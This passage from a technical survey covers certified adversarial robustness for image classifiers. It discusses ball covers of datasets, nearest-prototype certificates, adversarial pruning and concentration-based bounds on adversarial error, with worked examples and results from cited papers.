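In this example, twelve points have the same label: (0,0), (0,2), (1,1), (2,0), (2,2), (3,1), (4,0), (4,2), (5,1), (6,0), (6,2) and (3,7). The first eleven form a narrow strip, and (3,7) is an outlier.

At η = 2, the optimal cover has three balls, centred at (1,1), (5,1) and (3,7). No cover can use fewer balls, because the points (0,0), (6,0) and (3,7) are more than 4 apart from each other.

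Greedy cover needs four balls. It first chooses (3,1), whose ball contains seven points, while no other ball contains more than six. This leaves the outlier and two points at each end of the strip uncovered. The two ends are too far apart to share a ball, so the method adds (1,1), then (5,1), then (3,7). The first ball was a poor choice because two other balls were needed anyway and would have covered everything in it.

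With k = 3 and data-point centres, the smallest possible radius is 2. The next smaller distance in the data is 1.41, and at that radius no ball contains more than five points. The outlier needs its own ball, so the other two can cover at most ten of the remaining eleven points.

Farthest-first starting from (0,0) next chooses (3,7), at distance 7.62, and then (6,0). The point (3,1) is 3.16 from its nearest centre, so the covering radius is 3.16, or 1.58 times the optimum. Starting from (1,1) instead gives a radius of 2.83. Adding a fourth centre at (3,1) reduces the first run's radius to 2, so farthest-first also needs four balls at η = 2.

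| Three centres chosen by | Centres | Covering radius | Points within 2 of a centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum over data points | (1,1), (5,1), (3,7) | 2.00 | 12 |
| Greedy cover, stopped early | (3,1), (1,1), (5,1) | 6.00 | 11 |
| Farthest-first from (0,0) | (0,0), (3,7), (6,0) | 3.16 | 9 |
| k-means | (1.33,1), (5,1), (3,7) | 1.67 | 12 |

k-means can settle on the centres shown, and they happen to give the smallest radius possible with free centres. Random selection usually does much worse on this measure. Three out of four random draws leave out (3,7), and the radius is then at least 5.10.

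Greedy cover has the largest covering radius in the table but leaves only one point more than 2 from a centre. Farthest-first has about half that radius but leaves three such points. If the certified radius at every centre allows for points up to 2 away, the greedy centres give a better error bound.

### A common radius or one for each centre

Using a common radius for all the balls simplifies the optimisation, but the error bounds also hold when the radii differ. After assigning the points, an analyst can shrink each ball's radius to the distance from its centre to its farthest assigned point. This requires no new certificates, and balls that failed the test R ≥ r + ε at the common radius may now pass. In the optimal cover of the twelve points, assigning (3,1) to the ball at (1,1) leaves radii of 2, 1.41 and 0.

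Labels also limit how large a useful ball can be. Let b be the distance from a centre to the nearest data point of another class. A certified radius R of at least b would imply a clean error. If a model has few clean errors, R is therefore below b at nearly all centres. A ball with r + ε ≥ b will almost certainly fail, so an analyst can replace it with smaller balls before certifying anything.

The certificates can also set the radii. The analyst certifies one centre and, if the prediction there is correct, removes every point of its class within R − ε of it, where R is the certified radius. The analyst then chooses the next centre from the remaining points. A centre with a large certified radius can remove many points at once, and the analyst never tries to certify a ball larger than the model can support. The resulting cover is specific to one model and one perturbation budget ε. With randomised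 smoothing, the analyst must also fix each certificate's failure probability in advance, based on the largest number of centres the procedure might certify.

### Outliers and partial covers

The k-centre objective depends only on the point farthest from its centre, so a few outliers can determine the radius for the whole dataset. Farthest-first is especially sensitive to them because it selects a distant point at every step. In the example, it selected the outlier as its second centre.

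Sener and Savarese deal with this by letting their integer program leave a limited number of points uncovered. In the notation used here, each point i gets another variable uᵢ, equal to 1 if it is left uncovered. The constraint for point i becomes aᵢ₁s₁ + … + aᵢₙsₙ + uᵢ ≥ 1, and the sum of the uᵢ cannot exceed the chosen limit.

Leaving out (3,7) allows three balls at (1,1), (3,1) and (5,1) to cover the other eleven points with a radius of 1.41 instead of 2. Counting the uncovered point as an error adds 1/12 to the bound. On a dataset of 10,000 points, leaving out 100 adds one percentage point, which is often worth accepting to make all the balls smaller. The analyst can instead certify an uncovered point directly, which is the same as giving it a ball of radius 0.

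The guarantee for greedy cover also improves when some points can be left uncovered. By the inequality above, the uncovered share after t steps is at most e^(−t/m), so covering 99% of the points takes at most about 4.6m balls, however large the dataset is. For a fixed number of centres, greedy selection covers at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) times as many points as the best choice of centres.

### How the number of balls grows with dimension

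Dividing a square of side 1 into squares of side 0.1 gives 100 pieces, and dividing a cube in the same way gives 1,000. In D dimensions, pieces of side s number (1/s)^D. Each piece fits into a ball whose radius is a fixed multiple of s, and the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power D. The number of balls needed to cover a region therefore grows as

N(η) ≈ C × (1/η)^D

where C depends on the size and shape of the region.

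The relevant D is the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways the inputs vary. It can be much smaller than d. Photographs of an object on a turntable may have 3,072 numbers each, but only the angle changes, so they lie along a curve with D = 1. Fifty balls of radius 0.1 centred along the curve can cover it if its length is 10.

The table starts from a cover with 500 balls.

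| Intrinsic dimension D | Balls needed to halve the radius | Radius with ten times as many balls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 32% of the original |
| 5 | 16,000 | 63% |
| 10 | 512,000 | 79% |
| 20 | 524 million | 89% |

In the last two rows, nearly every point in a dataset of 60,000 would become its own centre long before the radius halved. An analyst can estimate D by covering the data with balls of radius η, covering it again with balls of radius η/2, and taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the second number of balls to the first. If 500 balls become 4,000, D is about 3. The estimate is too low when the number of balls at η/2 is close to the number of data points.

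This growth limits the practical use of asymptotic results. *Is Adversarial Training with Condensed Dataset Effective?* (Chen, 2024), a set of talk slides, gives a guarantee for training on covers whose radius shrinks to 0 as the number of balls grows. The adversarial loss at budget ε + η then approaches the lowest possible loss at budget ε. But for data with D = 10, reducing η to a tenth of its value takes ten billion times as many balls.

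### Chen and Selvan's experiments

Chen and Selvan tested covers as small training sets. Their first dataset has 898 points in the plane with four labels, D, I, K and U. Points with different labels are at least 0.2 apart. With ε = 0.05, the largest radius that satisfies their separation condition is η = 0.05. Solving the integer program at this radius gave a smallest cover of 75 balls, or about 12 points per ball.

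They trained a small network in several ways and attacked it with l∞ perturbations of up to 0.05, using projected gradient descent. Robust accuracy is the share of points on which the attack failed to cause an error. The l2 cover also suits this attack, because the l∞ distance between two points is never larger than the l2 distance.

| Training data | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
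|---|---|---|---|
| All 898 points | Standard | 100% | 88.20% |
| All 898 points | Adversarial, budget 0.05 | 100% | 91.65% |
| 75 centres | Standard | 100% | 89.09% |
| 75 centres | Adversarial, budget 0.05 | 99.89% | 90.53% |
| 75 centres | Weighted adversarial, budget 0.10 | 100% | 95.43% |

The last row uses the larger budget ε + η from the weighted-loss theorem, and it gives the best result with a twelfth of the data. But the network trained on all the points did not use this larger budget, so the gain over it may come from the stronger perturbations rather than the cover. The differences are also small. The best network resisted the attack on 34 more of the 898 points than the network adversarially trained on the full data. Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of points, which suggests a single run for each row. Because the classes are so far apart, a classifier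 with 100% robust accuracy exists, but none of the five networks reached that accuracy.

The paper's discussion of these results gives robust accuracies of 78.85% and 75.82%, which do not appear in its table. They may be left over from an earlier version, so the table's figures are safer to cite.

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Chen and Selvan fixed the number of centres at between 50 and 500. The resulting radii were too large for the separation condition, so they trained at budget ε instead of ε + η and no longer had the guarantee. They compared the covers with random subsets and with distribution matching, which creates synthetic images with overall statistics similar to those of the full dataset. The robust accuracies below are for l2 attacks with budgets of 1.36 on MNIST and 0.84 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. The clean accuracies come from separate networks with standard training.

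| Training data | MNIST, clean | MNIST, l2 robust | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, l2 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 98.08% | 83.29% | 81.64% | 32.50% |
| 500 random points | 95.47% | 75.23% | 65.42% | 24.42% |
| 500 optimised centres | 96.10% | 65.46% | 62.89% | 18.59% |
| 500 synthetic images | 94.51% | 35.50% | 63.76% | 8.50% |

The optimised centres did much better than the synthetic images under attack, but about 10 percentage points worse than random points on MNIST and 6 points worse on CIFAR-10. The standard deviation across runs was at most 3.3 points, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the gaps. The learning rate might explain part of them, because Chen and Selvan set it much lower for the covers than for the other datasets.

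Their explanation is that the separation condition fails on these datasets, while a random subset may represent the data distribution better. This is plausible, because in the example with twelve points the outlier is one of the three optimal centres, so it makes up a third of the training set but only a twelfth of the data. Weighting the loss corrects the proportions, but the network is still trained on only one example from each crowded ball. Chen and Selvan (2025) develop the idea of matching distributions further in *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation*. They measure how well a small dataset replaces a large one by the difference between the two in a chosen criterion, such as adversarial loss. A small covering radius keeps every data point close to a centre, but it does not ensure that the centres are distributed like the data.

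These results don't show that random points make better certificates, because the experiments compare networks trained on different subsets, while a cover used for certification is applied to a network that is already trained. For that purpose, a random subset can never have a smaller covering radius than the optimal centres. The robust accuracies are also only estimates, because they come from attacks.

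The large radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are more relevant to certification, because some centres must fail the test at a common radius when the separation condition does not hold. If each centre's certificate fixes the largest possible ball there, minimising the covering radius is not quite the right goal, because the error bound depends on how many points lie within R − ε of a suitable centre. Greedy selection for a partial cover optimises for that number directly.

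## Classifiers built from the balls themselves

A class-pure cover can act as a classifier by giving each input the label of its nearest centre. Prototype classifiers work this way, and nearest-neighbour classification is the case where every training point is a centre. A certified radius for these classifiers follows directly from the distances to the centres, so they need no separate certification method.

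### The half-difference certificate

Let a be the distance from an input x to the nearest centre of the predicted class, and b the distance to the nearest centre of any other class. Moving x by a distance t changes its distance to each centre by at most t. Afterwards, some centre of the predicted class is at most a + t away, and every other centre is at least b − t away. The prediction therefore stays the same while a + t < b − t, which gives the certified radius

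R = (b − a)/2

The guarantee applies to perturbations strictly smaller than R, because there may be a tie at a distance of exactly R. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, prove this using only the triangle inequality, so it also holds for other metrics.

In l2 distance, a slightly longer calculation gives a larger radius. The boundary between a centre u of the predicted class and a centre v of another class is the hyperplane halfway between them. The distance from x to this hyperplane is

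(‖x − v‖² − ‖x − u‖²) / (2‖u − v‖)

The distance from x to the hyperplane equidistant from u and v is their half-difference multiplied by (‖x − v‖ + ‖x − u‖)/‖u − v‖, which is at least 1. For an input at (0, 0), with u at (0, 0.05) and v at (0.2, 0), the half-difference is 0.075 and the distance to the hyperplane is 0.091. With many centres, an analyst can take u as the nearest centre of the predicted class and use the smallest distance over all v.

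Finding the exact radius takes more computation. For each centre v of another class, the inputs closer to v than to any centre of the predicted class form a polyhedron, and the exact radius is the distance to the nearest of these polyhedra. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) computes this distance in polynomial time by solving convex quadratic programs, whereas the corresponding problem for a ReLU network is NP-complete. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the paper's nearest-neighbour classifier had a lower robust error than a convolutional network.

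### The guarantee for every covered point

Suppose the centres are data points and the cover is class-pure with radius η. Each covered point then has a centre of its own class within η. Every centre of another class is at least Δ away, because Δ is the smallest distance between data points with different labels. If η < Δ, the classifier labels the point correctly, and its certified radius is at least

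(Δ − η)/2

With Δ = 0.2 and η = 0.05, this is 0.075. At any smaller budget, the clean error and the original-label adversarial error on the dataset are both zero.

Chen and Selvan's 898 points in the plane have this separation, and 75 balls of radius 0.05 cover them. An l∞ perturbation of 0.05 moves a point in the plane by at most 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.071 in l2 distance. The nearest-centre classifier built from the centres of those balls therefore provably resists the attack on all 898 points. The best of their five networks resisted it on 95.43% of them.

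Using fewer, larger balls reduces the guaranteed radius. The last two ball counts below are rough estimates, scaled from the 75 balls using the growth rule for two-dimensional data.

| Covering radius η | Balls for the 898 points | Guaranteed radius when Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 898 | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 75 | 0.075 |
| 0.10 | about 19 | 0.050 |
| 0.15 | about 8 | 0.025 |

No classifier can guarantee more than Δ/2 at both points of the closest differently labelled pair, so the guarantee in the first row is the best possible for all the points.

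If the centres are not data points, as with k-means, a centre of another class may lie up to η closer than any data point of that class. The guarantee then falls to (Δ − 2η)/2, or 0.05 in the example. Computing the half-difference at each point avoids relying on either worst case.

Both Δ and η must be l2 distances, because the budget is an l2 distance. An l∞ value for Δ is safe because it never exceeds the l2 distance, but it may be smaller than necessary. An l1 value for Δ is unsafe because it can be up to √d times the l2 distance. An l∞ value for η is also unsafe, because the l2 distance can be up to √d times as large.

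### How densely a sample must cover the data

The guarantee so far applies only to points in the dataset. For it to hold for every input that can occur, each such input must lie close to a centre. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) studies data on a manifold, a smooth curve or surface such as the curve formed by the turntable photographs. A sample is a δ-cover if every point of the manifold lies within δ of a sample point.

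Their condition uses the distance ρ from the manifold to the nearest point that is equally close to two classes. They prove that nearest-neighbour classification is correct everywhere within ε of the manifold if δ ≤ 2(ρ − ε), leaving ties aside. In l2 distance, ρ is half the separation Δ between the classes, so the condition becomes

ε ≤ (Δ − δ)/2

The guarantee for a manifold has the same form as the one for a dataset, but it requires the separation Δ and covering radius δ of the whole manifold. A sample can overestimate Δ and underestimate δ because it may omit points that would change them.

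Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare nearest-neighbour classification with an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees correct answers only within ρ of each training point. By the triangle inequality, this training requires δ ≤ ρ − ε, which is half the covering radius that nearest-neighbour classification allows. With Δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, nearest-neighbour classification works with δ = 0.1, while adversarial training requires δ = 0.05. On a ten-dimensional manifold, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as many points.

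When the data don't lie on a low-dimensional manifold, the number of examples needed can be impossibly large. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) considers data in the unit cube for which some classifier is robust in l∞ distance. With enough examples, nearest-neighbour classification then reaches at least 99% robust accuracy at a smaller perturbation budget. If the classifier is instead assumed to be robust in l2 distance, the number of examples needed may grow like cᵈ × d^(d/2) for some constant c. A cube's diagonal is √d times its side, so keeping points in the same cube close in l2 distance requires much smaller cubes. For d = 50, the factor d^(d/2) alone exceeds 10⁴².

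### When the classes are not separated

A single mislabelled image beside a correctly labelled one can bring Δ close to zero and make the guarantee useless. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) shows that more data can make this worse. Under mild continuity conditions, the robustness radius of nearest-neighbour classification shrinks to zero as the sample grows, wherever both labels have positive probability. If 5% of the labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random, the clean error can approach 9.5%, but almost every input will eventually have a differently labelled neighbour very close to it.

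Taking a majority vote among the k nearest neighbours improves robustness if k is large enough. Wang and colleagues prove that the vote approaches the robustness of the Bayes optimal classifier, the one with the lowest possible clean error, when k is at least of order √(dn log n). For the 60,000 MNIST training images, this is about 23,000 before any constant factor, which is almost four times the roughly 6,000 images of each digit.

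They therefore suggest removing training points until opposite labels are far enough apart. Their method first protects points with reliable labels from removal. A protected point's label must match that of a clear majority of its neighbours, and every training point within r must have the same clear majority label among its own neighbours. With the settings of their experiments and 2,000 training points, the method checks 157 neighbours of each point and requires more than 95% of them to share a label. It then keeps the largest set that includes every protected point and has no two points with opposite labels within r of each other. In a large sample, the resulting classifier has a robustness radius of at least r − 2τ at inputs that have enough data within τ and lie well inside the region of one label.

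Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, propose a simpler rule called adversarial pruning. It keeps the largest subset in which differently labelled points are at least 2r apart, without protecting any points. It joins differently labelled points less than 2r apart with an edge, then removes as few points as possible to eliminate all edges. For two classes, a matching algorithm solves this exactly in time proportional to m√n, for n points and m edges. With three or more classes the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice the minimum number of points. Even if more points are removed than necessary, those that remain have the required separation.

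After pruning, Δ is at least 2r for the kept points. If all of them are centres, each has a certified radius of at least r. Using a cover of radius η instead lowers this bound to r − η/2. At perturbation budgets below r, the classifier with all kept points as centres can err only on the removed points, so their share of the original data is an upper bound on both the clean and the adversarial error.

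The actual increase in clean error depends on which points the method removes. In the example with ten numbers, a budget of 0.4 requires points with opposite labels to be 0.8 apart. Removing two points is enough, and there are three ways to choose them.

| Points removed | New threshold | Clean error | Adversarial error at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 and 0.1 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −0.6 and −0.2 | −0.45 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
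| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Pruning doesn't improve the classifier here, because nearest-neighbour classification on all ten points also has its threshold at −0.05. Pruning helps more when a point has a stray label. If the number 1.5 were labelled "not positive", the unpruned classifier would reproduce that label, with a clean error of 0 and an adversarial error of 0.5. Removing 1.5 along with −0.2 and 0.1 raises the clean error on the given labels to 0.1 and lowers the adversarial error to 0.3. If the stray label was a mistake, the extra clean error comes from counting a correct prediction as wrong.

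Wang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary and adversarially trained nearest-neighbour classifiers. Their method resisted attacks better at every tested budget on a two-dimensional synthetic dataset and an abalone dataset with seven features. On MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, it was slightly less accurate at small budgets and more accurate at large ones. These accuracies, estimated using attacks, suggest that pruning reduces accuracy more when the data are sparse for their dimension.

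The two pruning methods also target different classifiers. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) points out that Wang and colleagues' method becomes robust where the Bayes optimal classifier is robust, but that classifier may have a small robustness radius. The paper proves that adversarial pruning approaches the classifier with the lowest adversarial error at budget r. This suits someone with a fixed budget, but *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) argues against imposing the same radius everywhere, because a large radius causes errors where the classes are close together and a small one gives up robustness where they are far apart. If clean error matters more, an analyst can keep all the points and count those whose certified radius is too small.

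### Data concentrated on small volumes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what a data distribution must look like for any robust classifier to exist. They call a distribution in d dimensions concentrated if some set S contains at least 1 − δ of its probability and has a volume of at most

Vol(S) ≤ C e^(−dε)

for a constant C. Here δ is a small probability. This is a different property from the one that the concentration function h measures.

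They prove that if a classifier has an adversarial error of at most δ, at least one class must be concentrated in this sense. That class has at least 1 − δ of its probability at points whose whole ε-ball receives the class's label. These points lie at least ε inside A, the region the classifier assigns to the class. When the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality implies that the volume of this inner part is at most (1 − ε)ᵈ ≤ e^(−dε) times the volume of A.

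Data can satisfy this condition without lying near a curve or surface. With d = 784 and ε = 0.1, (1 − ε)ᵈ is about 10⁻³⁶, but shrinking a ball's radius from 1 to 0.9 reduces its volume by that factor.

Small volume alone does not imply that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set, so the converse also requires the classes to be separated. Each class k needs a set Sₖ that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Under these conditions, Pal and colleagues construct a classifier with adversarial error of at most δ + γ. It assigns label k to every input within ε of Sₖ and not within ε of any other class's set. If a point of Sₖ is more than 2ε from the other sets, every perturbation of size ε stays in the region labelled k.

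This proof uses the separation but not the small volume. The theorem's condition is a version of Δ > 2ε for the whole distribution, with δ and γ allowing for exceptions. A union of balls around the centres of class k could serve as Sₖ, but proving how much probability it contains requires a statement about unseen data. The theorem also gives no practical way to find the sets in general.

A separation of ε is not enough to rule out conflicts, although Pal and colleagues suggest that a better proof might need only that much. If two equally likely points have different labels and lie 1.5ε apart, neither is within ε of the other, but their ε-balls overlap, so every classifier has an adversarial error of at least one half.

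### Certified polyhedra for unions of subspaces

For a practical classifier, Pal and colleagues assume that each class lies near its own low-dimensional linear subspace, a line or plane through the origin or its higher-dimensional counterpart. They classify an input x by reconstructing it from a few training points:

1. Form the polytope of all vectors v for which the dot product with every training point is between −1 and 1.
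2. Multiply x by a constant λ and find the closest point of the polytope.
3. Find the training points whose constraints hold with equality there. These identify the face of the polytope that contains the closest point.
4. Give x the majority label of these training points.

All inputs that project to the same face receive the same label. These inputs form a polyhedron, obtained by extending the face outwards along the training points that define it (or their negatives) and dividing the result by λ.

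Suppose there are only two training points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with different labels. The polytope is the square with corners at (±1, ±1). With λ = 5, the input (0.6, 0.1) becomes (3, 0.5), and the closest point in the square to it is (1, 0.5), on the right-hand side. The certified region contains every input whose first coordinate is at least 0.2 and whose second is between −0.2 and 0.2. The input can move any distance to the right without changing its label, but moving up by 0.1 takes it to the region's edge.

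The polyhedra can therefore extend much further than a ball in some directions, but in general they neither contain the balls certified by randomised smoothing nor lie inside them. For an l2 budget, only the largest ball around x that fits inside the polyhedron matters, and its radius is 0.1 in the example. In high dimensions, computing this radius exactly can require an impractical number of constraints.

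Pal and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST images scaled to an l2 norm of 1. Their classifier used 10,000 training images and was about 97% accurate on 100 test images. They attacked a smoothed convolutional network with perturbations that stayed inside their own certified polyhedra.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Subspace classifier, certified accuracy inside its polyhedra | about 97%, at all tested budgets |
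| Smoothing, certified accuracy | below 10% from a budget of about 0.06 |
| Smoothing, accuracy under the restricted attack | below 10% from a budget of about 0.4 |

Random guessing among ten digits is right 10% of the time. The polyhedra contain large perturbations that change the smoothed network's prediction but provably do not change the subspace classifier's. The attacker could not leave the polyhedra, so the results do not show that the subspace classifier has an adversarial error of 3% at an l2 budget of 0.4. A separate black-box attack without that restriction found perturbations that changed the subspace classifier's prediction.

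The figure of 0.06 also depends on the smoothing settings. With the 100 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence given in the experiment's description, the certified radius cannot exceed 1.5σ, however robust the network is. Pal and colleagues tuned neither method. Their certificate took 11.7 seconds per image on one processor, so it does not save computation either.

### Natural images and learned features

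Nearest-centre rules work reasonably well on MNIST, where Voráček and Hein's classifier reached 97.3% clean accuracy. They do poorly on natural images because pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows. Two pictures of the same dog can be further apart than pictures of a dog and a cat against similar backgrounds. The guarantee of (Δ − η)/2 can hide this problem, because it gives zero error on covered training points even if the classifier mislabels most new photographs. An analyst should compute the half-difference on held-out images and count every wrong answer as an error.

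The usual reply is to measure distances between features from a neural network φ. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, moving an image by t moves its features by at most L × t. A certified radius R in feature space then gives a radius of R/L in pixel space. For a cover with separation Δ_φ and radius η_φ in feature space, the guarantee is

(Δ_φ − η_φ) / (2L)

*Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (2020) derives the corresponding result from the hyperplane between two cluster centres, again with L in the denominator. Multiplying all features by ten does not improve the guarantee, because it also multiplies L by ten. Learned features cannot raise the guarantee for all the data above Δ/2 either, because the closest differently labelled images, Δ apart in pixels, are at most LΔ apart in features. Learned features help by bringing images of the same class together, which makes η_φ small relative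 to L and lets a few centres classify new images correctly.

Most standard feed-forward networks have a finite Lipschitz constant L, but Brau and colleagues emphasise that a useful certificate also requires L to be known and the resulting radius to be large enough. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) tries to keep L small by adding noise to training images and penalising the network when the features move too far. It then uses one centre per class. The table gives clean accuracy and the average l2 perturbation that an attack needed to change the label.

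| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary features | Clean accuracy, Lipschitz training | Average perturbation, ordinary | Average perturbation, Lipschitz training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.82% | 98.09% | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.18% | 76.49% | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette | 76.40% | 67.19% | 0.387 | 0.414 |

Imagenette contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The training clearly helped against this attack only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 percentage points and did not increase the perturbation needed, although it helped against small l∞ attacks.

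Khan and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not provide certificates. Their target for L was 0.032, but 95% of the sampled CIFAR-10 pairs exceeded it. The average stretch on those pairs was 0.081, and the true Lipschitz constant must be at least as large. Dividing by 0.032 would therefore overstate the guaranteed radius by a factor of at least 2.5. Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so a proof needs an upper bound on L, and a loose bound makes the certified radius smaller.

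Other recent work looks for a usable constant without retraining the whole network. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) certifies a classifier in the feature space of a pretrained network and converts the radius with a local Lipschitz constant around each input. A local constant can be much smaller than a global one, but it must hold throughout the certified ball. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) instead adds Gaussian noise to the network's input. Randomised smoothing limits how fast a label's probability can fall, and the paper proves that the same limit holds for a smoothed robustness score. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, a score of 0.9 cannot fall below about 0.78. The constant, 1/σ, is known in advance, but estimating the score requires sampling, which nearest-centre certificates avoid.

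Some impressive results do not convert feature distance to pixel distance. According to Khan and colleagues, Voráček and Hein's classifier reached 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with LPIPS, a distance between network features that approximates human judgements of similarity. The certificate covers perturbations within a given LPIPS distance, but does not bound the error for an l2 budget in pixels. Pal and colleagues also applied their subspace classifier to CIFAR-10 features, including LPIPS features, and left open whether small pixel changes can greatly change those features.

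Networks designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, such as those of Hu and colleagues, remove the need to estimate L. A nearest-centre rule on their features has a certified radius of half the difference between the two feature distances. But with one centre per class, this rule is a linear classifier of the features, so there is no general reason to expect its certified radius to exceed that of the network's usual final layer.

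## Estimating the lowest adversarial error with a union of balls

Every classifier trained on real images makes some clean errors. Under the error-region definition of adversarial error, an attacker succeeds on every input within ε of a point the classifier gets wrong. The number of such inputs depends on where the errors are. If the errors are spread evenly through the data, almost every input may be close to one, but the same number of errors clustered far from most of the data may affect few other inputs. The concentration function gives the lowest adversarial error possible for a given rate of clean error.

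### The concentration function and its link to adversarial error

Write E for a set of inputs and E_ε for its expansion. The concentration function is

h(α, ε) = inf { Pr(E_ε) : Pr(E) ≥ α }

The infimum (inf) is the minimum, or the value that the probabilities approach if no set attains a minimum.

A classifier with clean error α has adversarial error at least h(α, ε). To prove this, let E be the classifier's error region, so that Pr(E) = α. The attacker succeeds on an input x exactly when some point of E lies within ε of x, that is, when x is in E_ε. The adversarial error is therefore Pr(E_ε), which is at least h(α, ε) because E is one of the sets in the definition of h.

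The proof uses only the classifier's error region, so it applies to every architecture and training method. For the same reason, it cannot give a better bound. Any set E is the error region of some function, one that agrees with the true labelling outside E and gives a wrong label everywhere inside it. If every such function counts as a classifier, h(α, ε) is exactly the lowest adversarial error possible with a clean error of at least α.

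The function never decreases as α or ε grows. A larger α leaves fewer sets to choose from, and a larger ε makes every expansion at least as large. The function is never below α, because an expansion contains the original set. At α = 0 it is 0, so the argument gives only a trivial lower bound on the adversarial error of a classifier that makes no clean errors.

### Distributions in which small errors spread quickly

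For some distributions, mathematicians can bound h without data. Suppose the d numbers in an input are independent, and a set E has probability α. A known inequality then implies that the inputs differing from some member of E in at most b places have a probability of at least 1 − e^(−b²/d)/α. If an image had 784 independent black or white pixels, a classifier with a clean error of 1% would have an adversarial error of at least 54% against an attacker who can switch 65 pixels, an l2 distance of √65, or about 8.1. Switching 85 pixels, a distance of 9.2, would raise the adversarial error to at least 99%.

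*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) shows that the value of h at α = 1/2 is enough to prove results of this kind. If the clean error exceeds 1 − h(1/2, b₁), the adversarial error is above one half with a budget of b₁, and therefore at least h(1/2, b₂) with a budget of b₁ + b₂.

The first part follows by contradiction. Suppose that expanding the error region by b₁ gave a set with a probability of at most one half. The remaining inputs would form a set S with a probability of at least one half, and the expansion of S by b₁ would have a probability of at least h(1/2, b₁). The probability outside this expansion would be smaller than the clean error, so the expansion would include part of the error region. Some point of S would then lie within b₁ of an error, which contradicts the definition of S. The second part follows by expanding the error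 region again, since its first expansion already has more than half the probability.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies the task of classifying which of two concentric spheres an input lies on, with inputs spread evenly over each sphere. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a clean error of 1% implies that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. In a random sample of 10,000 points from that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. Three kinds of trained network came close to the theoretical limit on the average distance to the nearest error, so on this dataset they could be made much more robust only by reducing their clean error.

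In real images, each pixel depends strongly on its neighbours, and nobody has a formula for the distribution the images come from. We therefore have to use data to estimate whether a small clean error on MNIST or CIFAR-10 forces a large adversarial error. Mahloujifar and colleagues developed a method for this in 2019.

### Why the search uses a union of balls

Calculating h directly would require knowing and comparing the probabilities of infinitely many sets. Mahloujifar and colleagues instead estimate each set's probability by the share of a sample it contains, and search only among unions of T balls. They look for T balls that together contain at least a share α of the sample, while their expansion contains as little of it as possible.

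Balls suit this search because they are easy to expand. Expanding a union of l2 balls by ε adds ε to each radius, so a data point is in the expansion if it lies within r + ε of the centre of any ball of radius r. For a more complicated set, such as the inputs to which a neural network gives a certain answer, even deciding whether a point lies within ε of the set is difficult.

Expanding a union of T balls gives another union of T balls, so both the region and its expansion belong to a simple family, which limits overfitting when the sample is large. The proof that the estimate converges to h relies on this. When Mahloujifar and colleagues tried other families, including sets defined by a neural network, the results on training and test data differed greatly.

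### The greedy algorithm

Finding the best T balls is a hard combinatorial problem, so the algorithm places them one at a time. Let A be the data points inside the region so far, and B the data points inside its expansion so far. Both start empty. At step t, the algorithm does the following:

1. Calculate m = αn − |A|, the number of points that the region still needs. Allow every whole number k from m/(T − t + 1), rounded up, to m.
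2. For each data point u and each allowed k, set r to the distance from u to its k-th nearest neighbour among the points outside A.
3. Count the points outside A within r of u, which would be new to the region.
4. Count the points outside B within r + ε of u, which would be new to the expansion.
5. Calculate the score, the number of points new to the expansion minus the number new to the region.
6. Choose the u and k with the lowest score. Add the ball of radius r around u to the region, and update A and B with its new points.

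After T steps, the region contains at least a share α of the data, and |B|/n is the estimate of h(α, ε).

Using only data points as centres reduces an infinite number of possible centres to n, but it also excludes many good regions, because the best centre may be far from any data point. Restricting the radii to distances from the centre to data points, however, loses nothing. A ball gains a point only when its radius reaches the distance to that point, so a radius between two such distances can enlarge the expansion but adds no points to the region.

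The lower limit on k makes each ball contain at least an equal share of the images still needed. With α = 0.05 and T = 5 on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the region must contain 2,500 images, so the first ball must contain between 500 and 2,500. If it contains 1,500, the other four balls must add 1,000 more, and the second must add between 250 and 1,000. At the last step the lower and upper limits are equal, so the final ball must add all the images still needed. Without the lower limit, the algorithm could use its early balls on single isolated images and leave one huge ball for the end.

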